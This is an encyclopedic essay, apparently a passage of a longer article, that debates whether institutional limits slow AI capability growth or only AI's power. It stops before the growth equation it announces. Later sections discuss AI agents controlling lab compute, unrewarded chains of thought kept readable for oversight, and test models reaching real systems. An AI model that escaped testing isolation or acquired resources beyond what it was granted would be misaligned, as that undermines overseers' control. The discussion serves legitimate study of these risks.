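# Do limits on institutional access slow AI capability growth, or only AI's effect on the world?

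## What institutional access is and why it might limit an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. Some skeptics doubt that it could happen, because solving problems takes money, colleagues, legal rights and other people's cooperation as well as intelligence, and a machine may have little of these. One reply is that an AI working on AI inside a laboratory needs only the computers and code that the laboratory already has. If so, lacking these other resources would limit AI's effect on the world, but not necessarily how fast AI improves.

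### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

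Good had written something similar six years earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing an even better one, and at that point they will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The 1959 wording combines two events that could happen separately, machines getting better at making machines and machines taking over the rest of science.

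The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010) in a way that makes its assumptions easier to see. Let G be a measurable ability, such as skill at programming, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G that a system x could build into another system. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, if humans can build something with more G than they have, and if every gain in G from there on brings at least a proportionate gain in G′. Suppose the ratio δ of the first machine's G to its designers' is 1.1. Its G′ is then at least 1.1 times theirs, so it can build a machine with at least 1.1 times its own G. A hundredfold gain takes log<sub>δ</sub> 100 rounds, or about 49. If the gains instead halve each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, G levels off about 21% above its starting point.

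None of this guarantees that anyone builds the next machine. Chalmers therefore adds the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents a system from using its capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters include disasters, unwillingness, deliberate prevention and shortages of resources. Chalmers expected energy to last for many generations of machines and thought much the same about money and "other social resources". A skeptic who stresses institutions thinks he dismissed the possibility of a shortage of those other social resources too quickly.

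### One model, two jobs

Suppose an AI company gives a model two jobs. The first is to speed up a training program, the code that turns data and computing time into a new model. The second is to open a bank account and lease a building.

For the first job, the model reads the code, finds where chips sit idle, rewrites those parts, and runs the old and new versions on the same data. It needs permission to read and change the code, some time on a computing cluster, and test data. A few people inside the company must agree to this, perhaps only once, when they set up the model's account. After that, the test is whether the new version runs faster and trains an equally good model.

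The second job may take less intelligence than the first, but it needs the agreement of strangers. FinTech Weekly points out that rules for opening bank accounts assume a customer with a legal identity, a home address and documents the bank can verify, and software cannot hold a passport or sign a legal agreement. A landlord wants a tenant who can be held responsible for the rent. The model might also be unable to set up a company to act through. ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in financial crime, notes that most countries, if not all, implicitly require the founder to be a person, meaning a human or an existing legal entity. In the United Kingdom, the applicant must give the name and address of every initial shareholder.

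| Task | What the model needs | Who must agree | What settles whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a training program | Permission to read and change code, time on chips, test data | Whoever runs the company's accounts, perhaps also an engineer who reviews the change | A timer and a quality check |
| Open a bank account | Legal identity, address, documents | The bank, under rules set by the state | The bank's acceptance of the customer |
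| Lease a building | A signature that binds someone to pay | The landlord and, in a dispute, a court | Their acceptance of the signature |

The first job requires operational access, which is technical permission to use particular resources, such as a code repository, a computing cluster or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The other two require institutional standing, which a person or system has when people and organisations recognise it as entitled to act, for example to sign, own, hire, publish officially or give orders. Institutional access is a looser term for whatever a system can use or do because an institution lets it, whether through its own standing or somebody else's.

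An AI agent can have wide operational access to a business without having legal standing, as a store in San Francisco shows. An agent called Luna manages the store for Andon Labs, which studies how AI agents behave in everyday situations. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). A post under the agent's name, *On Running a Real Business*, lists a bank account, email and a phone system among its tools. But the company's two human founders signed the lease, as one of them explained in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Andon Labs is also the formal employer of the two full-time workers Luna hired, Fortune (2026) reported. Luna's use of the account, the building and the staff therefore depends on the company's legal standing.

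Banks already deal with a milder form of this arrangement, in which agents check balances and move money for customers who have their own accounts. In *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, Zor Gorelov argues that banks urgently need a "know your agent" framework. The opposite arrangement is also common. A company director may have the right to order a training run but no login for the cluster.

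### Why a signature works

In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle describes what standing consists of. A pocket knife works through its physical structure alone, but a twenty-euro note works only as long as people collectively accept that it counts as money. Searle calls the note's function a status function, and gives the general form as "X counts as Y in C", meaning that a person or thing X has the status Y in a context C. Presidents and professors get their powers this way, and so do corporations, which Searle thinks have no physical existence beyond the records and people that represent them.

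Statuses can build on one another. In the lease example, certain marks count as a signature, the signature counts as an agreement, and the agreement counts as a right to occupy the building. Statuses also connect to other institutions. The tenant pays the rent from a bank account and in a currency, both of which are status functions too. Each status gives people what Searle calls deontic powers (rights, duties, permissions and obligations), which give them reasons to act regardless of what they want. The landlord, for example, is obliged to hand over the keys on the agreed day even if someone has since made a better offer.

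One way to tell standing from operational access is to ask what would happen if everyone later learned that the model should never have done the job. A training program it sped up would still run faster, but a bank could freeze an account it opened on finding that no lawful customer stands behind it. In this respect a login is more like the knife than the banknote, because a valid password opens the repository whoever types it. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since somebody with standing had to issue the password, and Searle's own list of deontic powers includes permissions.

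Standing can also arise without the law. Searle imagines a group whose members say that they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives. By treating Sally as the boss, they make her the boss, without any rule or ceremony. On this account, an AI could acquire some standing inside an organisation because the staff came to defer to it, though that would not oblige a bank to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* discusses Searle's theory alongside sociological theories and accounts that treat institutions as solutions to coordination problems. The contrast between the two jobs probably holds under any of these theories, since under each of them a lease requires other people to play their part.

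### Thinking that a team does

Institutions confer rights, but they also divide up mental work, and some skeptics care more about the division of work. The standard example comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard US Navy ships. One person usually navigates alone at sea, but near a port the calculations may be more than any individual can manage, so a team takes over (Hutchins 1993, *Learning to navigate*).

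Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how the crew of one ship fixes its position while entering San Diego harbour. The routine involves up to ten people and usually repeats every three minutes. On a signal, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship take bearings on three landmarks and report them over an intercom. A recorder logs the bearings and reads them aloud, and a plotter draws them on the chart as three lines that form a triangle around the ship's position. The navigator supervises and interprets the result. Naval regulations and standard training shape each role, and nobody is aware of the whole process at any one moment. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats the team as a single cognitive system and argues that groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of their members.

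The sailors on the bridge need both kinds of access. They need instruments and an intercom, and they also need their posts. The recorder writes down a bearing because it comes from the sailor whose job is to report it, and would presumably ignore a sharp-eyed passenger who shouted a number down the line. If a research team consisted entirely of copies of a model, the copies would also need some way to divide the work and decide whose results to trust. A study of sailors cannot show whether that requires anything like rank or only well-organised message channels.

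### The separation claim

The reply to the skeptics is the separation claim, the view that limits on institutional access constrain AI's outside impact but don't affect how fast its capabilities grow. Capability here means what a system can do on a task when it has the tools and permissions the task needs. Power, the ability to change one's environment, also depends on resources and institutions. The claim is appealing because of the software feedback loop, in which AI writes the software that produces better AI. That work is entirely virtual, and AI labs have direct access to their own workflows, as Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes. In an essay that shaped much of the skeptics' position, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that our environment, rather than our brains, is now the bottleneck to our intelligence. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet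 on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length.

Limits on access can apply to an AI or to the company it works for. A model with no standing may work for a company that owns chips, employs engineers and buys electricity. The model's lack of standing might then not slow capability growth, although the company would be in trouble if it lost its own standing. The separation claim could therefore mean only that the AI needs no standing, or it could be the much stronger claim that growth would continue at the same speed whatever happened to the lab's dealings with the outside world.

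There are broadly three positions. The first is that the separation claim is true and access limits do not affect growth, so an AI that cannot open a bank account or lease a building would improve as fast as one that can do both. The second is that access limits do affect growth, but through specific inputs that can be measured. Chips are the obvious example. Forethought distinguishes the software loop from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which it helps produce more of them, and both of these involve companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. Other inputs include permissions, money and data from outside the lab. On this view, growth slows when one of these inputs runs short and recovers when the lab finds more of it or a substitute.

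The third position is that institutions affect capability growth throughout, because research is itself institutional. The sociologist of science Bruno Latour took a strong view of this kind, holding that major discoveries belong to whole scientific subcultures and their instruments, not to isolated scientists. If he is right, giving a lab more chips and permissions would not remove the limit, which lies in how a community selects problems and comes to accept results. A defender of the separation claim would answer that a lab full of AI systems might be such a community.

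### What "constrain" can mean

People who agree that institutions constrain an intelligence explosion may still disagree about the effect of those constraints. The strongest claim is that limits on access stop AI capability growth. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run short of resources such as energy. He also considers that people might block the development of more capable AI by legal, financial or military means. On a small scale, a lab's progress would stop if it lost its building and electricity supply.

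A constraint could also slow growth without stopping it. Chalmers quotes an early scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which AI systems work on making computers faster. Computer speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings take only four years in total. Suppose each round must also wait three months for approval. Ten doublings then take about six and a half years instead of four, and no later doubling takes less than three months. Growth eventually stops accelerating, but it is still rapid, at about sixteenfold a year.

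The size of a slowdown also depends on the baseline. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster than normal and have computers, but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that AI progress might go 50 times faster. That is 95% less than the thousandfold speed-up, but still far faster than today. The limit in this case is mostly the time that experiments take on computers, but any estimate of how much institutions slow progress has the same ambiguity.

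Finally, access limits might change which capabilities grow. Chalmers allows that programming ability could amplify itself without improving the ability to solve social problems, wage war or make peace. This might happen because one of the two jobs gives the model much more feedback than the other. A training program can return a result within minutes, and the model can run it repeatedly. A negotiation over a lease may take weeks, and the model learns nothing from it if the landlord refuses to deal with software. According to the post under Luna's name, which mentions suppliers who stop replying, running a real business teaches the agent things "pure computation can't". This is weak evidence, since a language model may describe its own learning inaccurately, but the idea is reasonable. Chalmers thought that such gaps might close anyway, because a system that is very good at design but poor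 at negotiation could still build another system that negotiates well.

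## Whether the skeptics' argument is about intelligence or about power

If the separation claim is right, the skeptics have found a limit on power and mistaken it for a limit on intelligence. Whether they did depends on their premises, some of which concern how a system gains ability and others what it can do with the ability it has. François Chollet mixed the two kinds of premise in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate them more carefully in their framework, "AI as normal technology", but they too make a claim about capability growth.

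### Chollet's premises

Chollet attacked a version of Good's story that starts with a "seed AI" only slightly better than people at solving problems. He thinks this story treats intelligence as a property of a brain, and assumes someone could improve it without changing anything around the brain. The passages quoted in MIRI's reply contain six main claims.

1. Intelligence is situational. By the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, so Chollet concludes that every intelligence is specialised. He asks whether a new human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. This claim is about gaining ability.
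2. A mind needs an upbringing. Children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had a small vocabulary and no writing. This is also about gaining ability.
3. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and the rest of civilisation. Civilisation may eventually build a superhuman AI, but no individual could, and no single AI could build its own superior. This is mainly about gaining ability.
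4. Exceptional intelligence does not bring equally exceptional power over one's circumstances. This is about using ability.
5. The environment is the bottleneck, because people's opportunities do not outpace their cognitive potential. This could mean that they have too few chances to learn or too few chances to act.
6. Systems that improve themselves do so at a roughly steady pace, because other parts of the system hold them back and opposing forces arise. Chollet's main example is science. This is about gaining ability.

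Chollet's essay is therefore mostly about growth, and a defender of the separation claim cannot answer it just by conceding that an AI without standing would have little power. But Chollet supports one of his claims about growth with evidence about power. He writes that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably not become more capable than a smart person. Otherwise, he argues, people with very high IQs would already have exceptional control over their surroundings. But a brilliant person may have little influence because they lack ability, or because they lack money, a post or anyone willing to listen. An engineer with excellent designs builds no bridges if no city will hire them. The observation about high-IQ people supports the fourth claim but gives little support to the others.

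### Yudkowsky's and Barak's replies

Yudkowsky replies to the no-free-lunch argument that the theorem averages over every possible problem, including those in which the past doesn't help predict the future, whereas the real world is more orderly. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) probability of heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule can't beat guessing on a fair coin, but it learns the bias of any other coin, which makes it more general than a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. A person is more general still, because they also notice when heads and tails alternate. So even if nothing is good at every problem, some minds can learn to solve many more real-world problems than others.

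Yudkowsky also accepts that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but he sees no proof that it needs much. He suggests that an AI might take three days to learn to control an octopus's body. His main evidence comes from the board game Go. Human players learn from a huge store of past games and from stronger opponents, yet the program AlphaGo Zero overtook them all in three days by playing against itself.

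AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a system can sometimes do without civilisation's store of knowledge. It is weaker evidence about AI research as a whole, because Go suits learning by self-play unusually well. The rules fit inside a computer, and the program can tell who won each game. AlphaGo Zero needed chips and electricity, but it didn't need anyone to agree that a move was good. Speeding up a training program resembles Go in this respect, but other parts of AI research may not.

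Yudkowsky disputes the claim that only a civilisation can build a superhuman AI, pointing out that no general rule stops a single system from going further than humanity has. The chess computer Deep Blue had already done so. He also describes a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine poorly because speech is slow. If he is right, institutions partly make up for bad communication between people, and copies of a model that share information directly might need less of that help. However, chess suits a lone player better than some other tasks do. Sailors fixing a ship's position, for example, have to take bearings from both sides of the ship at once, which even a very talented sailor couldn't do alone.

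Yudkowsky answers the claim about the environment with his thought experiment of the sped-up AI researchers, who might make progress 50 times faster. He guesses that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed them up fivefold at most. If these guesses are even roughly right, thinking speed is a bottleneck in AI research. The experiment assumes that the fast researchers already have computers and permission to use them. It doesn't cover cases where they need something from outside.

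As for steady progress, Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has grown exponentially. He argues that people notice bottlenecks and work around them, which is why growth did not end when some medieval economy ran short of wheat. This is a fair reply to the claim that bottlenecks always prevent exponential growth. But people worked around those shortages by trading, borrowing and hiring, all of which require standing, so economic history can't show that a system without standing could do the same. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, but he blames human bureaucracies and doesn't expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. He therefore concedes that institutions can slow research itself, at least while people run it.

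His remaining replies are about power. He argues that human brains are all very similar, so the modest influence of the cleverest people is weak evidence about what a mind a hundred times larger and a million times faster could do. He compares this to inferring from the smartest chimpanzees that no human could walk on the Moon. He also argues that an AI that could design proteins to order might build its own machinery and stop depending on the human economy. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't settle the question, because people relied on institutions as well as brains to reach the Moon. A laboratory would presumably also have to agree to make the AI's first designer protein.

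The computer scientist Boaz Barak expected to dislike the essay but agreed with parts of it. He accepts that people who greatly influenced history typically needed more than intelligence, and mentions the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he rejects the claim about steady progress. He thinks science has been accelerating because people use its results to get more results. For example, quantum physics helps people build computers, which in turn help physicists. He adds that a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

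Barak thus accepts Chollet's premise about power but rejects a premise about growth, and the two positions are consistent. He doesn't endorse the seed AI story either. He expects progress to keep accelerating because people apply better tools, without anyone simulating a population of geniuses.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They reject what they call "fast takeoff" scenarios. They also want to replace talk of intelligence with two concepts, capability and power, and they think power is what matters for AI's effects. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say one purpose of the distinction is to rebut the idea that "superintelligent" AI would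 make human labour superfluous.

The framework divides the path from an idea to its effects into four stages, and Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example of each. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. In early adoption, individuals use the product to create simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, society reorganises around the technology, for example through extreme personalisation. Each stage has its own speed limits. Users have to learn what a product is good for, and adaptation may require new laws or new ways of running an organisation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious.

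Better methods directly speed up only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore write that their argument for slow impact applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Here the skeptics themselves make a claim close to the separation claim.

They later make a stronger claim about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI. In the guide, they deny that RSI will lead to superintelligence, because of "external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI systems" that better technical design cannot remove. "Deploying" repeats their point about impact, but "building" suggests that something outside the lab also limits how fast capability grows.

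They offer several reasons to believe this, some more related to institutions than others. One is that Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers have herded around popular ideas. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and a single design, the transformer, has now dominated for most of a decade even though the number of AI papers doubles in under two years. The essay cites an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more difficulty breaking through in fields that publish more. In a note of September 2026, Narayanan adds that AI may make this worse because researchers who use similar models will tend to have similar ideas, though he suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt the companies relying on AI-led research.

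This could slow growth, but the limit comes from how a community chooses its ideas, so giving a model the right to sign contracts would not remove it. The limit is also not obviously external to the lab, since a company could assign some of its AI agents to pursue unfashionable ideas and give them chips to do it. This might not help much if the agents all had the same blind spots, but then the bottleneck would be a technical shortcoming of the models, which self-improvement might fix.

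A second reason has more to do with access. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argues that the outside world limits AI development itself. A system will often have to learn how to handle unusual cases "within real organizations doing real tasks", which it can do only if an organisation lets it in. The original essay contrasts AlphaZero, which mastered board games in hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because developers could safely add cars to the road only gradually. Narayanan names evidence that would count against this argument, such as AI systems that learn from games and then do well at open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations of the real world. The argument is the strongest justification he and Kapoor offer for the word "building".

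Narayanan's September note also describes a bottleneck inside the lab. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people with the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. Progress would then still depend on human speed. But he calls this bottleneck a good thing, because it keeps people in control, and suggests regulating the fully closed loop that would remove it. If it takes regulation to keep people in the process, a company might be able to remove them, and the bottleneck would last only as long as people chose to keep it.

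The sentence about building and deploying can also be read as a claim about power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and they think power is the property that matters. If "powerful AI systems" means systems with great power in their sense, building one requires resources and institutions by definition. On this reading, a lab could have an AI that improves very quickly at every task it attempts and still not have built a powerful system. Their claim would be true, but it would not be about the speed of capability growth.

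Their later writing fits this weaker reading better. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if RSI is achieved. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, perhaps through RSI, but insists that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. If external bottlenecks would keep capability growth slow even with RSI, it is hard to see why RSI would need an exception. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, wrote that human and organisational change will limit the pace of "societal transformation" more than progress in capabilities will. They list the prospects of RSI among the topics on which society needs more evidence.

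### Alexander's response

Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. He and his colleagues answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think the main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement. They expect it to begin in the next 2 to 10 years and to produce systems so capable that most of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI can't do will no longer hold.

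They argue that slow diffusion through society would not slow this process, because AI labs are the first to use their own models. Labs know how to use AI, face little regulation and can start using a new model immediately. Hospitals and courts may take years to adopt AI without delaying the next training run. Cotra makes a related point in the conversation with Narayanan. AI takes a long time to reach the most cautious adopters, but she wants to know where the first explosive consequences will appear, and that depends more on the most eager adopters.

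Alexander and his colleagues deny that two decades of work on self-driving cars reveal a fixed limit on how fast AI can learn. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. They suggest that people learn more than AI does from each hour on the road, and they expect AI to improve in this respect as it improves in others. This shows only that AI might come to need less outside data, not that it will need none. It is still a serious objection to any argument that assumes today's needs are permanent.

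They also agree that self-improvement will be gradual, but reply that the slope of Mount Everest is continuous too, and that doesn't make it safe to ski down. They expect a superintelligent AI to help overcome institutional obstacles outside the lab, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. This last argument assumes that the AI is already superintelligent, so it can't help show that institutions wouldn't slow its development before that point.

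Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer Alexander point by point because they thought his response mostly talked past them. In their guide, they explain that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is central to his view but not to theirs, and that they had said little about it because of the external bottlenecks. They add that researchers are nowhere close to RSI and that AI as a field may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms.

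Narayanan and Kapoor give a fuller answer in a dispute over forecasting. Their original essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Alexander and his colleagues replied that people evolved on the savannah without any pressure to forecast elections, so there is no reason for human performance to be near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they didn't mean biological ability. They count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so better AI also raises the human side of the comparison, and Chollet would probably agree.

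That answer matters for whether people will be left behind, but less for whether AI research will speed up. A team of people with excellent AI tools may keep pace with AI working alone, and both may be improving very fast. The guide addresses the argument that labs can adopt their own models immediately only in the sentence about building and deploying.

### The missing premise

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) splits the view that the skeptics oppose into three claims: AI will soon automate most of AI research and speed it up, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Someone can accept the first two claims and deny the third. The skeptics' argument about institutions also has two versions, one about intelligence and one about power.

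1. A system's power depends on its capability and on its access to resources and institutions.
2. Much of this access requires institutional standing.
3. Institutions grant standing at their own pace, and greater capability speeds them up only a little.
4. Therefore, a system's power can grow much more slowly than its capability.

The third premise is the most doubtful, since a very capable system might persuade people to act for it or achieve its goals without permission. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. But even if every premise is true, the conclusion is compatible with an intelligence explosion inside a lab. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether fully automated AI research could produce dramatically better systems within months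 on a fixed stock of chips. The main obstacles it considers are the number of experiments the chips can run at once and the time it takes to train each new model, neither of which depends on the AI's institutional access.

To get from "little power without standing" to "slow growth", the skeptic also needs the premise that some input to capability can be obtained only through standing. Without it, the inference fails for a lab that already has all the chips, code, data and electricity its models will need for the next ten years. A model there might have no standing and almost no power outside the building, and still improve as fast as its research allows. With this premise added, the argument about growth is as follows:

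1. Capability cannot keep growing quickly without more of some input, and nothing else can replace that input for long.
2. Only someone with institutional standing can obtain more of it.
3. Institutions supply it at a limited pace, which greater capability raises only a little.
4. Therefore, once existing stocks run out, capability growth slows to whatever pace that supply allows.

The qualification about stocks matters because faster research uses them up faster. Suppose a lab has enough outside data to last four years at its current pace. If AI speeds up both research and data use tenfold, the stock lasts about five months. Growth is explosive until the data runs out and slows afterwards unless the lab finds a substitute. In this example the skeptic is right about the long run, but the AI may have become far more capable by then.

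The second premise uses the word "someone" because the AI need not be the one with standing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. If it is the company and its models together, the company's standing may be enough, and the important question is how quickly the company can get what the models need.

Limits on power can also slow growth indirectly. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates faster improvement of models from their wider effects, much as the separation claim does, but then connects the two. Training is expensive, and companies eventually have to justify the cost with revenue. Customers also generate data and reveal where a model fails. If hospitals, banks and governments are slow to use AI, the lab may therefore have less money and information for the next model. The skeptics can make this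 argument whether or not the AI has any standing of its own. However, investors may pay for several generations of models before the revenue arrives.

The same essay points out that when a company has automated 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can limit its speed. If that 5% is a share of the original time and stays at human speed, the whole process can't run more than 20 times faster, however good the AI becomes. A twentyfold speed-up would still be very large, so a skeptic who relies on the remaining human work needs to show that it is a large share of the process or that it will grow.

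Candidates for the missing input include chips, electricity, money, data or feedback from the outside world, research work that AI can't yet do, and permission to use a lab's systems. They differ in how much standing is needed to get them, who needs that standing, and how long a lab can manage without more of them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considered a similar list of reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data, experiments, and computing power for training and running models. It concluded that it could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

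## How AI improves AI inside a lab, and what access each step uses

The separation claim should be strongest for research work, because a lab can supply this more easily than any other input that might run short. A lab improves its models in a cycle. Its researchers choose a question, write code, run small experiments and read the results. Periodically, they combine the changes that worked into a large training run, test the resulting model, and use it in the next round of research. AI research automation means handing these steps to AI systems. The table lists what an AI would need at each step. A "no" in the last column assumes that the lab already has the chips, electricity and data the step uses.

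| Step | What goes in | Operational access | Must anyone outside the lab agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Records of past experiments, published papers, known weaknesses of the current model | Permission to read internal records | No |
| Write code | The existing training code | The repository and a machine for running tests | No |
| Run small experiments | The new code and a sample of existing data | Time on the computing cluster | No |
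| Read the results | Logs and scores | Permission to read them | No |
| Train a large model | The best code so far and the full dataset | A large share of the cluster for months | Usually not |
| Test the model | The new weights and a set of test tasks | The weights and some isolated computers | Only for tests that involve outside experts, customers or live websites |
| Put it to work | The new weights | Servers to run the model, accounts on the lab's systems | Not unless a law or contract requires it |

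### One idea, followed through the cycle

Suppose an agent is looking for ways to make training cheaper. It reads the logs of an earlier run and finds that the model could predict some kinds of text, such as standard legal notices, almost perfectly after the first few days, so perhaps the lab could leave most of that text out. The agent needs the logs and some knowledge of what other people have tried to come up with an idea like this. It also needs judgement about which ideas to test, since a lab usually has too few chips to test them all.

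The agent then changes the code that feeds data into training so that it scores each document and skips the easiest ones. This is ordinary programming, and automatic tests catch many of the mistakes. AI was already a great help with this step by May 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, described "soft self-improvement" in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He meant that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, but the systems were not yet improving on their own.

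Next the agent trains small models, perhaps ten with the filter and ten without. It needs several of each because two runs that differ only in their random starting values give slightly different results. If each small run uses a thousandth of the computing of a full run, all twenty together use 2% of the computing of a full run.

Interpreting the results can be harder than writing the code. The filter might save 8% of the computing in these small models, 5% when the agent repeats the test with larger ones, and 2% with even larger ones. The first figure alone would justify using the filter, but the trend suggests it would save little or nothing at full size. The filter might also have made the models worse at something that none of the tests cover.

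If the idea survives, the lab combines it with many others and trains a large model, which Forethought estimates takes about three months. A bad training run wastes far more computing than a bad small experiment, so a company will probably want a person to approve the run even if no rule requires it. The lab then tests the model. Most tests can run on the lab's own computers, but they are not always reliably isolated from the outside world. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) mentions several cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real systems during testing.

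The last step is internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model within the company, often before any public release. The lab replaces the old weights with the new ones in its research agents, and the cycle starts again. This does not require customers to buy anything. The next cycle will be faster only if the new model is better at research than the old one, not just more pleasant to talk to.

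The AI never signs a contract, owns anything or represents the company in this process. Forethought adds that labs can generate all the data they need to automate this work, presumably because their own code, logs and discussions record how people do it. Chip design is different because specialists at other companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and pass it on by training apprentices.

### What labs already let agents do

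Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said AI agents already control part of the computing for the next generations of Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, and use it to run experiments. Professor Hannah Fry interviewed him on DeepMind's podcast in *Gemini and the path to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), an episode released on 19 November 2026. DeepMind's description of the episode lists recursive self-improvement among the topics (moon.fm, 2026).

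Two other articles describe the agents' role in more detail. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, writes that they plan the experiments and evaluate the results. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, writes that they also choose which experiments to run and manage the budgets. If this is right, agents at DeepMind do some work at each of the first four steps of the cycle. These details are less certain than the main claim because both articles are second-hand, and Schock relies on another outlet's summary of the interview.

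Google has not disclosed how much of the computing the agents control. With 1% of a cluster they could test small ideas, but with half of it they could largely determine what the next model looks like. It is also unclear which approvals the agents still need. To keep their reasoning readable, DeepMind does not reward, during training, the chains of thought that the agents write before acting. It hopes these will remain an honest record of what an agent intends, which people can check before it acts.

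Ten days after the podcast, the Financial Times published an interview in which Kavukcuoglu attributed Gemini's recent gains and more frequent releases to advances in recursive self-improvement, Radar Digital reports. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since October. Yet on the podcast he had said that a complete cycle, in which a system develops one generation after another without human intervention, was still far off. The two statements are compatible if he was using "recursive self-improvement" loosely in the interview. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors, which is much less than AI doing all of that work itself. The number of releases is also poor evidence of research speed, because a company can release more models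 by splitting one family into several.

A computing budget may give AI agents some standing inside the lab. If the budget is just a quota in the scheduling software, it is operational access, like a password. But if a human researcher who wanted those chips had to persuade the agents to give them up, the agents would have a little of the authority that Searle's imaginary group gave to Sally. The lab can grant this standing itself, without outside recognition.

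Unlike established labs, new companies don't start with a computing cluster. Axios reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a company founded to pursue self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Discovery Loop, which has computing power from Google and money from venture capital firms, plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first. The system may not need institutional standing to do the research, but the founders had to persuade investors and a supplier before it could begin.

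Handing a single step to AI can have quite a small effect. DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve looks for improvements to Google's low-level system code, tests them on simulations of Google's workloads and puts the successful ones into use. The news site ainews-intentmesh.pages.dev reports that this continuously recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. That is a lot of computers, but doubling what Google can do with its machines would take about a hundred gains of the same size. Whether improvements like these add up to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly they become harder to find and how much better AI gets at finding them.

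### The growth equation

The standard model of this process is a single equation:

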